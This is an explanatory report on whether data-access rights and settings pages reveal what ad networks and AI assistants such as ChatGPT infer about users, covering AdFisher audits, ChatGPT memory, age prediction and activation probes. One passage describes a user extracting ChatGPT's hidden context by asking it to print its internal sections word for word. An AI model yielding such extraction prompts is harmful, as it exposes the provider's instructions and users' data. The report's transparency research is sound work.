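# Can data access and profiling rights reveal what an AI assistant infers about its users?

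## What it would mean to check an inferred profile

In 2009 Google opened a web page, later known as Ad Settings, where people could see and edit some of the interests and demographic traits it had inferred from their browsing. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now build profiles of their users too, and they have richer material to work from. An advertising network mostly has data on which pages a person opens, while people tell an assistant about their jobs, illnesses and families in full sentences. An assistant's profile can also be far more detailed, because its notes can be any sentence at all rather than entries from a ready-made list of advertising interests, such as "Classical Music". A 2026 OpenAI post on ChatGPT's memory gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday.

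A user who wants to check an inferred profile can look at what the provider chooses to show or use legal rights to demand more. Google's page is a useful comparison for both approaches because researchers have spent years comparing what it displayed with the ads people received, and they found that it left things out.

### Google's page and its successor

Google launched the page on 11 March 2009 as the Ads Preferences Manager, together with a trial of what it called interest-based advertising. Until then, it had chosen ads mainly by what a person was doing at that moment, such as searching for a digital camera or reading a newspaper's sports page (Google, *Making ads more interesting*, 2009). Under the new system, Google would attach categories such as gardening, cars or pets to a person's browser, based on the sites the browser had visited, and use them to pick ads on YouTube and partner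 sites. The company accepted that this raised privacy questions and offered the page as part of its answer. People could view, delete or add categories, or opt out of the advertising cookie, the small file by which Google recognised the browser. The categories Google assigned were guesses, and in a notice to website owners that month, Google (2009) described them as the ones "we think they fall into".

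The page grew over the years. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) described a version that displayed inferred demographics next to interests. Google claimed more for its June 2018 redesign. *Greater transparency and control over your Google ad experience* (De Lurand Pierre-Paul, 2018) said the new page showed "all the different factors" used to tailor ads in a single view. The factors included Google's estimates of a person's interests, details the person had added to a Google account, and information from advertisers, such as a visit to their site. Users could switch off any of them.

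By late 2022 the entries included demographic labels such as "Homeowner", company names, locations and YouTube videos, as well as interests that Google arranged in a hierarchy up to six levels deep (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*). "Classical Music", for example, was under "Music & Audio", which was under "Arts & Entertainment".

Google had already told advertisers in May 2022 that a new hub called My Ad Center would replace Ad Settings (Hennessy, 2022, *Google I/O*), and it began rolling out the hub that October. According to Dischler (2022), in *Your ads, your choice*, people could ask for more or fewer ads on a topic or from a brand, and could adjust or turn off categories such as education, relationship status and line of work. They could also limit ads on a few sensitive subjects, including alcohol, gambling, and pregnancy and parenting.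 Ad Settings remained available to people who were not signed in. As of June 2026, Google's help page for My Ad Center describes controls over much the same things: the gender, age range and language in the account, the categories used for ads, past activity, and the general areas where the person has used Google.

### Stated facts and inferred ones

Most of the terms used to discuss such profiles come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU when they offer services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there, so a provider in California must comply with it for its European users.

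Article 4, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) reprints in *CHAPTER I*, defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An online identifier, such as the number in a cookie, can be enough to identify someone without a name. The *data subject* is the person the data are about, here usually the assistant's user. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here usually the assistant's provider. But when a bank puts a bought-in assistant on its website, the bank may be the controller and the assistant's maker only a *processor*, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. The customer would then have to address her requests to the bank.

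Every right discussed in the later sections covers only personal data, so a narrower definition of personal data would weaken all of them. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

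An *inference* is a statement about a person that someone, or some system, derived from other data rather than received from that person. Suppose a user tells an assistant "I am vegetarian" and the assistant stores a note that repeats this fact. Over the next few weeks she asks which cheeses to avoid and how much folic acid a supplement should contain, without explaining why. If the assistant now records "is probably pregnant", or begins to answer as though she were, it has made an inference. It may be wrong, because she may be asking for her sister. If it is right, she may not have wanted anyone to know yet. She can check the vegetarian note against her memory of what she typed, but she has no such record of the pregnancy guess and may never learn that it exists.

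European regulators make a similar distinction. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, separated three kinds of data in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017): data that people provide (such as answers to a questionnaire), data that a company observes (such as a phone's location), and data that it derives or infers (such as a credit score). The Working Party describes inferred data as "new" personal data.

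Inferences become personal data when they are applied to a particular person. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) gives the example of a statistic that 55 per cent of all teenagers are gamers. The statistic is not personal data, since it concerns nobody in particular. But when a company applies it to John, a teenager, and concludes that he is a gamer with a probability of 55 per cent, it produces personal data about him. Similarly, a general association between questions about folic acid and pregnancy is not personal data, but the conclusion that this user is pregnant is her personal data, whether or not it is true.

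Such conclusions come from *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as health, interests, economic situation or behaviour. The Working Party breaks this into three elements: the processing is at least partly automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate something about a person. Sorting customers by their known ages to get an overview of the clientele does not meet the last condition, because the business draws no conclusion about any individual. A system built to guess from a user's questions whether she is pregnant would meet all three. An assistant that only stores the note "vegetarian" is a less clear case, and much would depend on how the provider uses the note.

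Custers and Vrabec explain that the distinction matters because, if the GDPR's rights cover only data that people supplied or companies collected about them, using those rights will mostly return things people already know. Inferences would show them how a company sees them. But companies also consider their inferences, and the methods behind them, part of their competitive advantage, and may resist disclosing them by claiming trade secrecy. The GDPR's wording does not settle in general whether its rights cover inferences, and the answer can differ from one right to the next. Custers and Vrabec note that some American state privacy laws, including California's, more explicitly count inferences as personal information.

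### Four tests

Seeing a profile is only part of checking it. A visitor to Ad Settings could tell at once whether Google had her age right. She could not tell from the page whether Google held other guesses about her, or whether its advertising system made any use of the ones on display. So accuracy, which people tend to look at first, is the part they can judge without help, provided that the entry is there to be judged. The harder matters come down to four questions:

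1. Is the disclosure complete?
2. Is the thing shown the thing actually used?
3. Does changing it change how the person is treated?
4. Can anyone but the provider confirm this?

These tests were devised to compare advertising pages with assistants, and they draw partly on the properties that Datta and colleagues defined for Ad Settings. No statute or regulator prescribes them as a set.

Before anyone can assess whether a profile is complete, they need to define what it should include. Datta and colleagues proposed that if an advertising network infers an interest and serves ads based on it, the network's ad settings page should display that interest. Even this modest standard could not be measured exactly, because a network might show ads on a subject that merely correlates with the displayed interest. A complete profile is harder to define for an assistant. Stored notes can be counted, but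 it is not obvious what a full list would look like for guesses that arise while the model composes an answer and are never written down.

A page can list every note a provider has stored about a user and still not show what the assistant uses, because the assistant may rely on a separate summary that the user never sees. A page can also reproduce three notes exactly as the assistant receives them but omit seventeen others. A readable summary can fail more subtly, by fairly conveying the gist of a profile but dropping the one detail that shapes the answers.

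Datta and colleagues distinguished a weaker and a stronger version of the test concerning change. The weaker, which they called effectful choice, requires only that altering a setting has some effect on the ads, so that the control is more than a "placebo button". A setting would pass even if adding cars to a user's interests led to fewer car ads. The stronger version requires that removing an interest reduces the number of ads related to it. For the user in the example, the equivalent would be that deleting "is probably pregnant" stops the assistant from tailoring its advice to a pregnancy and from drawing the same conclusion again from the old chats.

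Google's ad controls can work as described and still leave the user unsure of the result. De Lurand Pierre-Paul wrote that switching off a factor would end the tailoring based on it, but that ads could still depend on the subject of the page, the time of day or any factor still switched on. A user who turned off football might therefore keep seeing ads for football boots because she had visited a sports shop's website. A change in treatment also does not reveal what the company has inferred. My Ad Center lets people limit ads about pregnancy, but someone who uses the option does not learn whether Google had guessed that she was pregnant.

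Users had only Google's word to confirm that its 2018 page showed every factor. Outsiders can test such a claim by experiment, but Datta and colleagues point out that an experiment can show that an effect exists and can't rule one out. If visits to certain websites change the ads but not the settings page, the page has omitted something. Outside testing can therefore show that a page is incomplete, but even a hundred trials without a discrepancy can't show that it is complete. With the controls, testing can confirm that a setting has an effect, and a single well-run experiment is enough to do so, but no number of experiments that find no effect can prove that it never has one.

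### The instruments

Several instruments could help a person answer these questions, and they differ in who decides what is revealed. On a settings page, the provider chooses which parts of their profile users can see and which they can change. A data export is a copy of account data that users download with a tool the provider has built. A subject access request under Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out whether a controller processes their data and obtain that data, along with information about the purposes of the processing, the recipients and the sources (Fraunhofer FOKUS, *GDPR Article 15*). The right to an explanation covers the reasoning behind certain automated decisions, and a provider might have to explain that reasoning where a copy of the data would make little sense on its own. The rights to rectification, objection and erasure let a person dispute an inference, object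 to the processing behind it or have the controller delete it. Researchers can also test the system without the provider's permission, either by running accounts that differ in one respect and comparing how the system treats them, or by asking people to hand over data they have obtained about themselves (data donation).

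## How well advertising settings pages revealed ad profiles

In 2014 Datta and colleagues tested Google's Ad Settings page with AdFisher, a program that browses the web as many simulated users at once. Without access to Google's systems, they controlled what each simulated user did online and compared the ads that user received with the entries on the settings page. In 21 experiments AdFisher ran 17,370 simulated users and collected more than 600,000 ads. Later studies recruited real users and looked at Facebook's page as well as Google's.

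### How AdFisher worked

Each simulated user, or agent, was a fresh copy of Firefox with no history or cookies. AdFisher ran the agents in batches of ten and split each batch at random into two groups. In a typical experiment, the agents in one group visited the 100 most popular websites on a subject such as substance abuse, while the other agents waited. AdFisher then saved every agent's Ad Settings page and collected the text ads that Google served on a news site, usually the Times of India. A hundred batches gave 500 agents in each group.

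Ads change from hour to hour as advertisers adjust their bids and use up their budgets. But AdFisher randomly chose which agents did the browsing and compared each agent only with others in the same batch, so these changes could not systematically favour one group.

The researchers then tested whether the two groups had received different ads. They gave the ads of 900 agents to a classifier, a machine-learning program that learned which ads were typical of each group. The classifier could find differences the researchers had not thought of, which they would have missed by only counting ads containing the word "alcohol". It then had to assign the remaining 100 agents to the two groups from their ads alone. If the browsing had no effect on the ads, it would be right about half the time.

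A classifier that guesses at random will sometimes be right more than half the time, so the researchers used a *permutation test* to work out how often chance alone would produce a score that high. Suppose that five of ten agents visited rehab sites while the other five waited, and that only the five visitors received rehab ads. If the visits made no difference, the labels "visited" and "waited" are arbitrary, and one can shuffle them among the agents to see how often the match is at least as good. There are 252 ways to choose five agents out of ten, and only one of them picks out all five that received the ads. Chance would therefore produce a match this good about 0.4 per cent of the time, a proportion called the *p-value*.

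AdFisher did the same with the classifier's score, using a million random shuffles that kept each agent within its own batch. The researchers called a result statistically significant if the p-value was below 5 per cent after correcting for the number of experiments. They chose this test partly because it does not assume that one agent's ads are independent of another's. That assumption would have been hard to defend, since all the agents drew on the same pool of ads.

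### Information missing from the pages

The substance-abuse experiment is the clearest evidence that Google's page was incomplete. After 500 agents had visited the 100 sites, their Ad Settings pages were all still empty. Yet Google showed these agents ads for Watershed Rehab, a drug and alcohol treatment centre, 3,309 times, or 16 per cent of all the ads they received. The agents that had waited received none. The classifier put 81 per cent of the test agents in the right group, and the corrected p-value was below 1 in 20,000. Three variations in July 2014, including one that collected ads from the Guardian's website, found the same pattern.

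In a similar experiment, agents that visited sites about disability received ads for mobility equipment 1,076 times, and the other agents never did. This time Google did add several interests to the settings page, but none directly concerned disability. A user who saw these entries could easily have taken them for the whole list. Sites about mental disorders, infertility and adult content produced no significant difference in the ads, so those experiments do not show whether the page was complete on these subjects.

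The rehab ads may have a less troubling explanation, which is that the treatment centre paid to show ads to people who had visited its website, a practice called retargeting or remarketing. The centre's site was among the 100 that the agents had visited, and the organisation behind the mobility ads was also on the list of disability sites. If retargeting was the cause, Google only had to recognise browsers that had opened a particular site, and nobody had to infer that the agents had a drug problem.

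Datta and colleagues themselves suspected retargeting but could not confirm it. They replied that Google had still learned that these users had visited the centre's website and had used this to serve them ads, without any sign of it on the settings page. They also noted that Google's rules prohibited retargeting based on health information.

Their reply holds for the standard they were testing, that users should be able to see all the data about them that the system uses to select ads. But if retargeting explains the ads, the experiment shows only that a list of interests can be accurate and still fail to account for ads that reach the user by another route. It doesn't show that Google had inferred a sensitive interest and hidden it. Google's 2018 redesign, which added information from advertisers to the page, was aimed at this sort of gap. The cause makes little difference to a user who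 shares a computer, since anyone else who uses it may see the rehab ads.

Reitinger and colleagues found a different sign that Google's Ad Settings page was incomplete. For a week in late 2022, 158 volunteers used a browser extension that saved their Ad Settings page after every fifth web page they visited. The extension also ran the researchers' model, which guessed people's interests from the pages they read. Sensitive subjects, such as health conditions and religion, made up 12 per cent of the distinct interests the model inferred, but only 3 per cent of those on Google's page. Google is unlikely to have lacked the data, because it had trackers on sites in all 58 sensitive categories.

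Google may have chosen not to infer sensitive interests, or it may have inferred them and kept them off the page, in which case an empty page would be misleading. Reitinger and colleagues did not compare the page with the ads, so they could not tell which was true. Their model was only about 71 per cent accurate, so its errors may explain some of the gap.

*Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) reported that Facebook's preference page was also incomplete, omitting Facebook's inferences about users' income range and home value. These were among the entries people might most have wanted to check.

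Even a complete page would soon have been out of date. In Reitinger and colleagues' study, the median participant's number of entries changed 28 times during the week. About two-thirds of the changes added at least one entry that had not appeared before, and by the end of the week a typical participant had accumulated about a third more entries than at the start. Google's page did not show that it was changing, or when and why it had added an entry.

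### Whether the entries were right

Google was good at guessing age and gender by 2022. Reitinger and colleagues compared its entries with what participants had said about themselves. Google had the right gender for 95 per cent of them and the right age range for 89 per cent, but it misclassified all four non-binary participants. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 501 people and found lower accuracy. The page often showed no age or gender, and when it did show one, it was right 65 to 74 per cent of the time. Google may have improved between the two studies, but they recruited different people and the later one was much smaller.

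For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues collected the profiles of 220 people in Pakistan and the United States from four preference pages: Google's, Facebook's and those of two data brokers, Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. They showed each person 20 interests picked at random from the Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 per cent of them. This reflects more on the profiles than on the pages, because a page can accurately display a poor profile.

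The four companies also had very different profiles of the same people. Facebook listed 524 interests for the average user, BlueKai 422, Google 42 and eXelate nine. Even after Bashir and colleagues sorted the interests into common categories, the median overlap between the Google, BlueKai and eXelate profiles was 25 per cent or less. A user who checked her Google page would therefore have learned little about what the brokers held.

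Google's newer My Ad Center has displayed labels for accounts that had not yet been used. For *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) opened 200 Google accounts in the summer of 2024 and left them unused for a week. By then Google had labelled 195 of them "Homeowners", 195 "Not Parents" and 194 "Moderately High Income". The researchers then asked Google's voice assistant scripted questions that a renter or a parent might ask. Within four weeks, eight of the ten accounts that posed as renters had the correct label, but every account that posed as a parent was still labelled "Not Parents". A user who saw such a label could easily think Google had inferred it from her behaviour, when it might be only a default.

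### Whether the entries were in use

An AdFisher experiment tested whether the gender setting on Google's Ad Settings page affected the ads Google showed. The program set the gender to female for half of the agents and to male for the other half, and then all of them visited the same 100 employment websites. In May 2014 the classifier could tell the two groups apart by their ads with 93 per cent accuracy. The ads that best identified the male group were for a coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

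Since the setting was the only systematic difference between the groups, the gender entry must have affected the ads. But when Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads had almost disappeared. Only 48 appeared, all to the male group, and the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant. The result therefore rests largely on one advertiser's campaign in one month, and it is uncertain how far it extends. The experiment still shows that users can learn little from a correct entry. A woman who opened her page would have seen her gender and could have changed it, but she would not have learned that it was reducing the number of ads she saw for highly paid jobs.

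Facebook tried to explain individual ads with a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations by buying Facebook ads, so they knew exactly which targeting criteria had been used. They found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, according to a summary by the campaign group Privacy International. Quartz reported that an explanation could cite the user's location even when the researchers had not specified one. According to *Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Facebook usually revealed only the least sensitive criteria, such as age and location, even though an advertiser might also have used more personal ones. Facebook told Quartz that it reviews ads before they run and aims to catch advertisers who try to disguise their targeting, but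 this would not improve the explanations attached to ordinary ads.

Ads have recently become harder to explain because advertisers no longer have to choose their audience in detail. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now offers an AI tool, Advantage+, that finds likely customers from people's past behaviour. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people. Many were for things available only in one area, such as houses for sale or events, so one would expect Facebook's explanation to mention where the user lived or what they had done online. For 67 per cent of these local ads, Facebook gave only generic facts, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

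Castleman and Korolova suspect that Advantage+ is responsible, but they could not see which ads had used it. If they are right, Meta could disclose every choice the advertiser made and the user still wouldn't know why she had received the ad.

### Whether edits changed the ads

Google's page was better at letting users control their ads than at showing them their full profiles. In one AdFisher experiment, every agent visited a website that caused Google to add "Dating & Personals" to its interests, and half of the agents then deleted the entry. Google showed an ad titled "Are You Single?" 2,433 times to the agents that kept the interest and 78 times to those that deleted it. In a separate experiment, agents that kept the interest received 109 ads containing the words "dating", "romance" or "relationship", and agents that deleted it received 34. Deleting the interest reduced related ads, as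 a user would expect, although the corrected p-value of 4.6 per cent was only just under the significance threshold.

The same was not clear for other interests. When agents deleted their fitness interests, the number of ads containing the word "fitness" rose from 16 to 21, while the number matching a longer list of keywords fell from 15 to 2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Datta and colleagues therefore showed that the control could work, but not that it worked for every entry.

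Castleman and Korolova ran a comparable test of Meta's "See less" control with real users in early 2024. They asked half the participants to choose "See less" for ads about either parenting or body weight control, then compared the ads they saw with those shown to people who had left the setting alone. The table shows the average share of ads on the topic in the first round and in the last round, a week after the change. Loosely related ads count as half.

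| Topic | Participants | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Left the setting alone | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | Chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | Left the setting alone | 2.9% | 16.1% |

For both topics, people who chose "See less" fared somewhat better than those who did not. Castleman and Korolova concluded that the control was ineffective because these differences were not statistically significant. That conclusion may be too strong, since the study collected at most 22 ads from each participant and could easily have missed a modest effect.

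The study's design may also have made the control look less effective. The researchers asked participants who had seen no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which could have prompted those companies to retarget them. Meta had promised that advertisers could no longer target these users by their interest in the topic, but that did not cover retargeting, which does not depend on an inferred interest. Castleman and Korolova included the visits deliberately because they thought a useful control should still work for people who keep browsing as before. That is a fair expectation from the user's side, since many people would choose "See less" to stop the ads, whatever caused them.

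Users can correct a label such as "Homeowners" in My Ad Center. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues confirmed that the new label appears immediately, but they did not collect ads, so their test does not show whether the correction changes the ads users see.

### What outsiders could confirm

These studies found omissions that no user could have found alone. A person has only one profile and one stream of ads, and cannot know what she would have seen had she browsed differently. AdFisher made that comparison with hundreds of simulated users, and researchers can apply the same design to AI assistants. Andreou and colleagues instead became advertisers, which gave them the true targeting criteria to compare against, but only for their own ads.

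In the summer of 2017, Bashir and colleagues visited the websites of dozens of large advertising firms and found only four with a working preference page. One of these, BlueKai's, displayed each interest as an image, presumably so that software could not easily copy the list. The researchers had to convert more than 40,000 images to text, and five students corrected the conversion errors by hand.

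The researchers then tried to trace the sources of the interests, using up to 100 days of each participant's browsing history and Google searches. For the median participant, this record could account for 45 per cent of the interests in the Google profile and less than 9 per cent of those in the other companies' profiles. Some of the rest may have come from older activity or other devices. BlueKai also bought data from partners, including other brokers, and its page attributed many entries to them. In most cases, though, neither the user nor the researchers could work out why an entry was there.

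Responsibility was just as hard to trace. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google had steered the executive-job ads towards men, whether the coaching service had asked for it, or whether an algorithm had learned that men clicked on them more often. Even with a thousand browsers, outside researchers lacked the records that Google and the advertiser could have used to find out.

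## Where an AI assistant holds what it infers about a user

Google's ad profiles were largely lists of categories. An AI assistant, by contrast, can hold its inferences about a user in six places, from short notes that anyone could read to numbers that exist only while the model is writing an answer.

In the earlier example, the user who asked which cheeses to avoid and how much folic acid a supplement should contain is Hanna, a 34-year-old vegetarian who teaches mathematics at a secondary school in Lyon. She is not pregnant, but her sister is, and Hanna has been asking on her behalf without saying so. The table shows what ChatGPT might hold about Hanna.

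| Place | What it might hold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | A note that she is vegetarian | Until she deletes it |
| Memory synthesised from many chats | A description of her job and tastes, and perhaps a pregnancy | Until the next revision |
| Past chats, files and connected apps | Her questions about folic acid, her sister's emails | As long as the originals remain available |
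| Labels and account metadata | "Under 18" | Until a new prediction or an age check |
| The model's activations | A guess that she is pregnant | While the model writes a reply |
| The model's weights | Faint traces of her chats, if OpenAI trains on them | As long as the model is in use |

### Saved memories

ChatGPT's oldest form of memory is a list of short notes, which OpenAI launched in April 2024. If Hanna types "remember that I'm vegetarian", ChatGPT stores that as a note. When she later asks for dinner ideas, ChatGPT can add the note to the model's *context*, the text that the model receives before it answers, so that it suggests vegetarian dishes. The note makes the prompt longer but doesn't change the model.

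According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can also save details that seem useful without being asked. Such a note could be the model's own inference, and it would look just like one that Hanna had dictated.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, even if they delete the chat it came from. This makes saved memories fairly easy to check, but they go out of date. If ChatGPT had saved a memory in October that Hanna was planning meals for a pregnancy, it could still be there two years later.

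### Dreaming

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls *dreaming*, that goes through a user's chats without a cue and records what seems worth knowing. It can therefore pick up details the user mentioned only in passing. At first dreaming supplemented the saved notes. The version that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026 can work without them, although some users can still switch back to the old list of notes.

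Dreaming is the stage at which the assistant is most likely to write down an inference that Hanna is pregnant. She never says so in her questions, and each question has other possible explanations. But dreaming combines material from many conversations, and her questions about soft cheese, folic acid and morning sickness together point fairly clearly to pregnancy.

The software developer Simon Willison obtained a detailed example of such a write-up in 2025 by asking ChatGPT to print four headed sections of its hidden context word for word. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduced much of the result. One entry called him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Others described him as often cross-checking information and expecting practical content even when he had asked for a playful tone. Willison probably never told ChatGPT about these two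 habits, so it would have inferred them from his behaviour over many months.

The text is only what ChatGPT printed on request, and models can make things up. A reader of the blog who tried the same prompt found several conversations misdated, one by a year. In July another reader reported that ChatGPT now refused the prompt, calling the sections internal notes. Still, Willison recognised himself in the description, and its detail would be hard to explain if ChatGPT had no stored material to draw on.

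The 2026 version also updates what it has written as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This fixes a weakness of the saved notes, but it could also carry a mistake forward. If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded that Hanna was due to give birth in March, it might describe her in April as the mother of a newborn and suggest dinners she can cook while holding a baby.

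OpenAI evaluates how well ChatGPT uses its memory by testing whether it carries facts into later chats, follows the user's preferences and keeps track of time. As OpenAI describes them, these tests do not measure how many false conclusions the background process adds to that memory.

If Hanna turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to her chat history, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves remain, so ChatGPT can draw new conclusions from them if she turns the setting back on.

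### Past chats, files and connected apps

ChatGPT can also go back to the original material, which may include past chats, files in the user's ChatGPT library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. The model can interpret the material when it needs it, so it does not need a stored conclusion about the user.

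Suppose Hanna has connected ChatGPT to her Gmail account, which contains a message from her sister with the details of the sister's scan appointment. When Hanna asks for help planning a trip in February, ChatGPT might find the message, mistake the appointment for hers and advise against a long flight. It would have made this inference while answering, from an email she didn't write and a question that wasn't about health.

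This material lasts as long as its source. If Hanna disconnects Gmail, ChatGPT can no longer read her messages, but chats that already used them stay in her history. ChatGPT may also put details about her into web searches to make them more specific. OpenAI gives the example of using a person's location and dietary preferences to help find a suitable restaurant.

Switching memory off stops ChatGPT from using these sources for personalisation, but still allows what OpenAI describes as limited uses of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

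### Labels and account metadata

ChatGPT also sorts accounts into categories, and these labels have more predictable effects than a sentence in its memory. The clearest case is predicted age. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a separate model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four of the model's inputs: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a later help page, adds the general topics the user talks about.

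Hanna could easily look like a teenager on these measures. She opened her account in September, uses it mostly between 4 and 10 p.m., and asks about quadratic equations. She gave her real date of birth when she signed up, but the prediction can override it.

An account with the under-18 label gets an experience called ChatGPT for Teens, which has no ads and reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. The user can see her age category in her settings. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. An "under 18" label may therefore mean either that the model classified Hanna as a teenager or that her age was uncertain.

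Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. Even a fairly accurate model could mislabel many adults if most accounts belong to adults. For example, if one account in ten belonged to a minor, a model that caught 90 per cent of minors but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults would label 90 minors and 45 adults as minors out of every 1,000 accounts. A third of the people in the teen version would then be adults. These figures are invented, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode.

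OpenAI can update its age prediction at any time, so an account may move into the teen version after years of adult use. The predictions stop once the user verifies her age with Persona, an outside company that may ask for a selfie, a government ID or both. Hanna therefore has to hand over more personal data to replace the prediction with her verified age.

Meanwhile, the synthesised memory may correctly describe her as a teacher. OpenAI mentions no step that would reconcile the memory with the age label, so her account could hold both a memory that she is a pregnant teacher and a label that she is probably a minor.

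Willison's 2025 printout suggests that ChatGPT's context also contained statistics about his account. Its last section, "User Interaction Metadata", gave the age of his account (237 weeks), his device, the local hour, his average message length and the share of his conversations that used each model. It also sorted his last 121 messages by topic and rated some of them, thirty as "good interaction quality" and nine as "bad interaction quality".

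It is unclear whether the ratings measured Willison's messages, ChatGPT's replies or how well the exchange had gone. It is also unclear whether they changed the answers he received, although anything in a model's context can affect its output. At least one of the statistics was odd, listing him as active on two days "in the last 1 day". Some others, such as the account's age and the topics discussed, resemble the signals OpenAI now uses to predict users' ages, but that does not show that the two systems share data.

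### Guesses the model makes while answering

A model can infer a good deal about someone without any stored information. In 2023 Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as the writers' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. *Language Models Model Us* found that even GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could accurately infer demographic traits from people's essays. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used machine learning to infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. It also suggested that models may learn links between wording and identity in training even when nobody designs them to.

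In the first two studies, researchers asked the model to guess. Hanna has not asked for a profile, so it matters more whether the model makes such guesses unprompted and uses them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model gives the rate for the euro, treating the user as French without saying so.

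*Transient inferences* are held in *activations*, the numbers a language model calculates while writing a reply. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of these numbers, and recalculates the list in one layer after another until it can choose the next word. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, each list has 4,096 numbers. An inference that the user is pregnant may show up as a pattern across many of them, though none is labelled "pregnant".

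Researchers look for such patterns with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the activations. To build one for gender, they run conversations with people whose gender they know through the model and record the activations at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for women and low for men. The researchers then test it on conversations that were not used to train it. If it predicts gender well, the activations contain information about gender, although this does not prove that the model uses it.

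*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that showed people their age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status, as read by probes from a version of Meta's Llama 2 while they chatted with it. The probes looked very accurate, scoring 94 to 98 per cent on test conversations. Users appreciated the dashboard, and it made them more aware of biased behaviour.

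But the text of those conversations was enough to reveal the users' traits. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on counts of words and short phrases in the same chats, without access to the activations, and it scored 92 to 98 per cent. The chats were role-played, and their writers had made the user's traits apparent on purpose. If a user mentions her grandchildren, for example, a reader can estimate her age without looking inside the model. Garg concluded that the high scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user's traits.

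Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, tested Llama 3.1 on real conversations from the PRISM dataset, whose participants had reported their own gender. They used a *decoder*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, instead of a simple probe. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent when they asked Llama directly.

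These figures are far below those for the role-played chats, but a decoder should also capture what the model infers, whether or not it is true. If the model wrongly infers that Hanna is pregnant, a good decoder should report "pregnant". Choi and colleagues therefore also compared their decoder with the model's *revealed belief*, the belief about the user that its behaviour implies. They asked the model to write a Wikipedia-style infobox or an obituary for the user and noted which gender it chose. The decoder matched this choice 73 per cent of the time, so it was better at detecting what the model assumed than what was true.

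Even the revealed belief was hard to measure. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They found only two requests that worked for gender in the smaller Llama model, and none for the larger one or for other traits.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the gap between artificial and natural chats. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user, then tested them on three small open models. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and are averaged across the categories of each trait. They measure how well a probe predicts the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user.

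| Model | Explicit clues | Natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

When Holmov and colleagues trained probes on natural conversations, the probes scored about 0.7 on such conversations. That is a large improvement, but a dashboard built on them would still often misreport what the model infers about its user. It would also cover only the 13 traits the researchers chose in advance, which do not include pregnancy.

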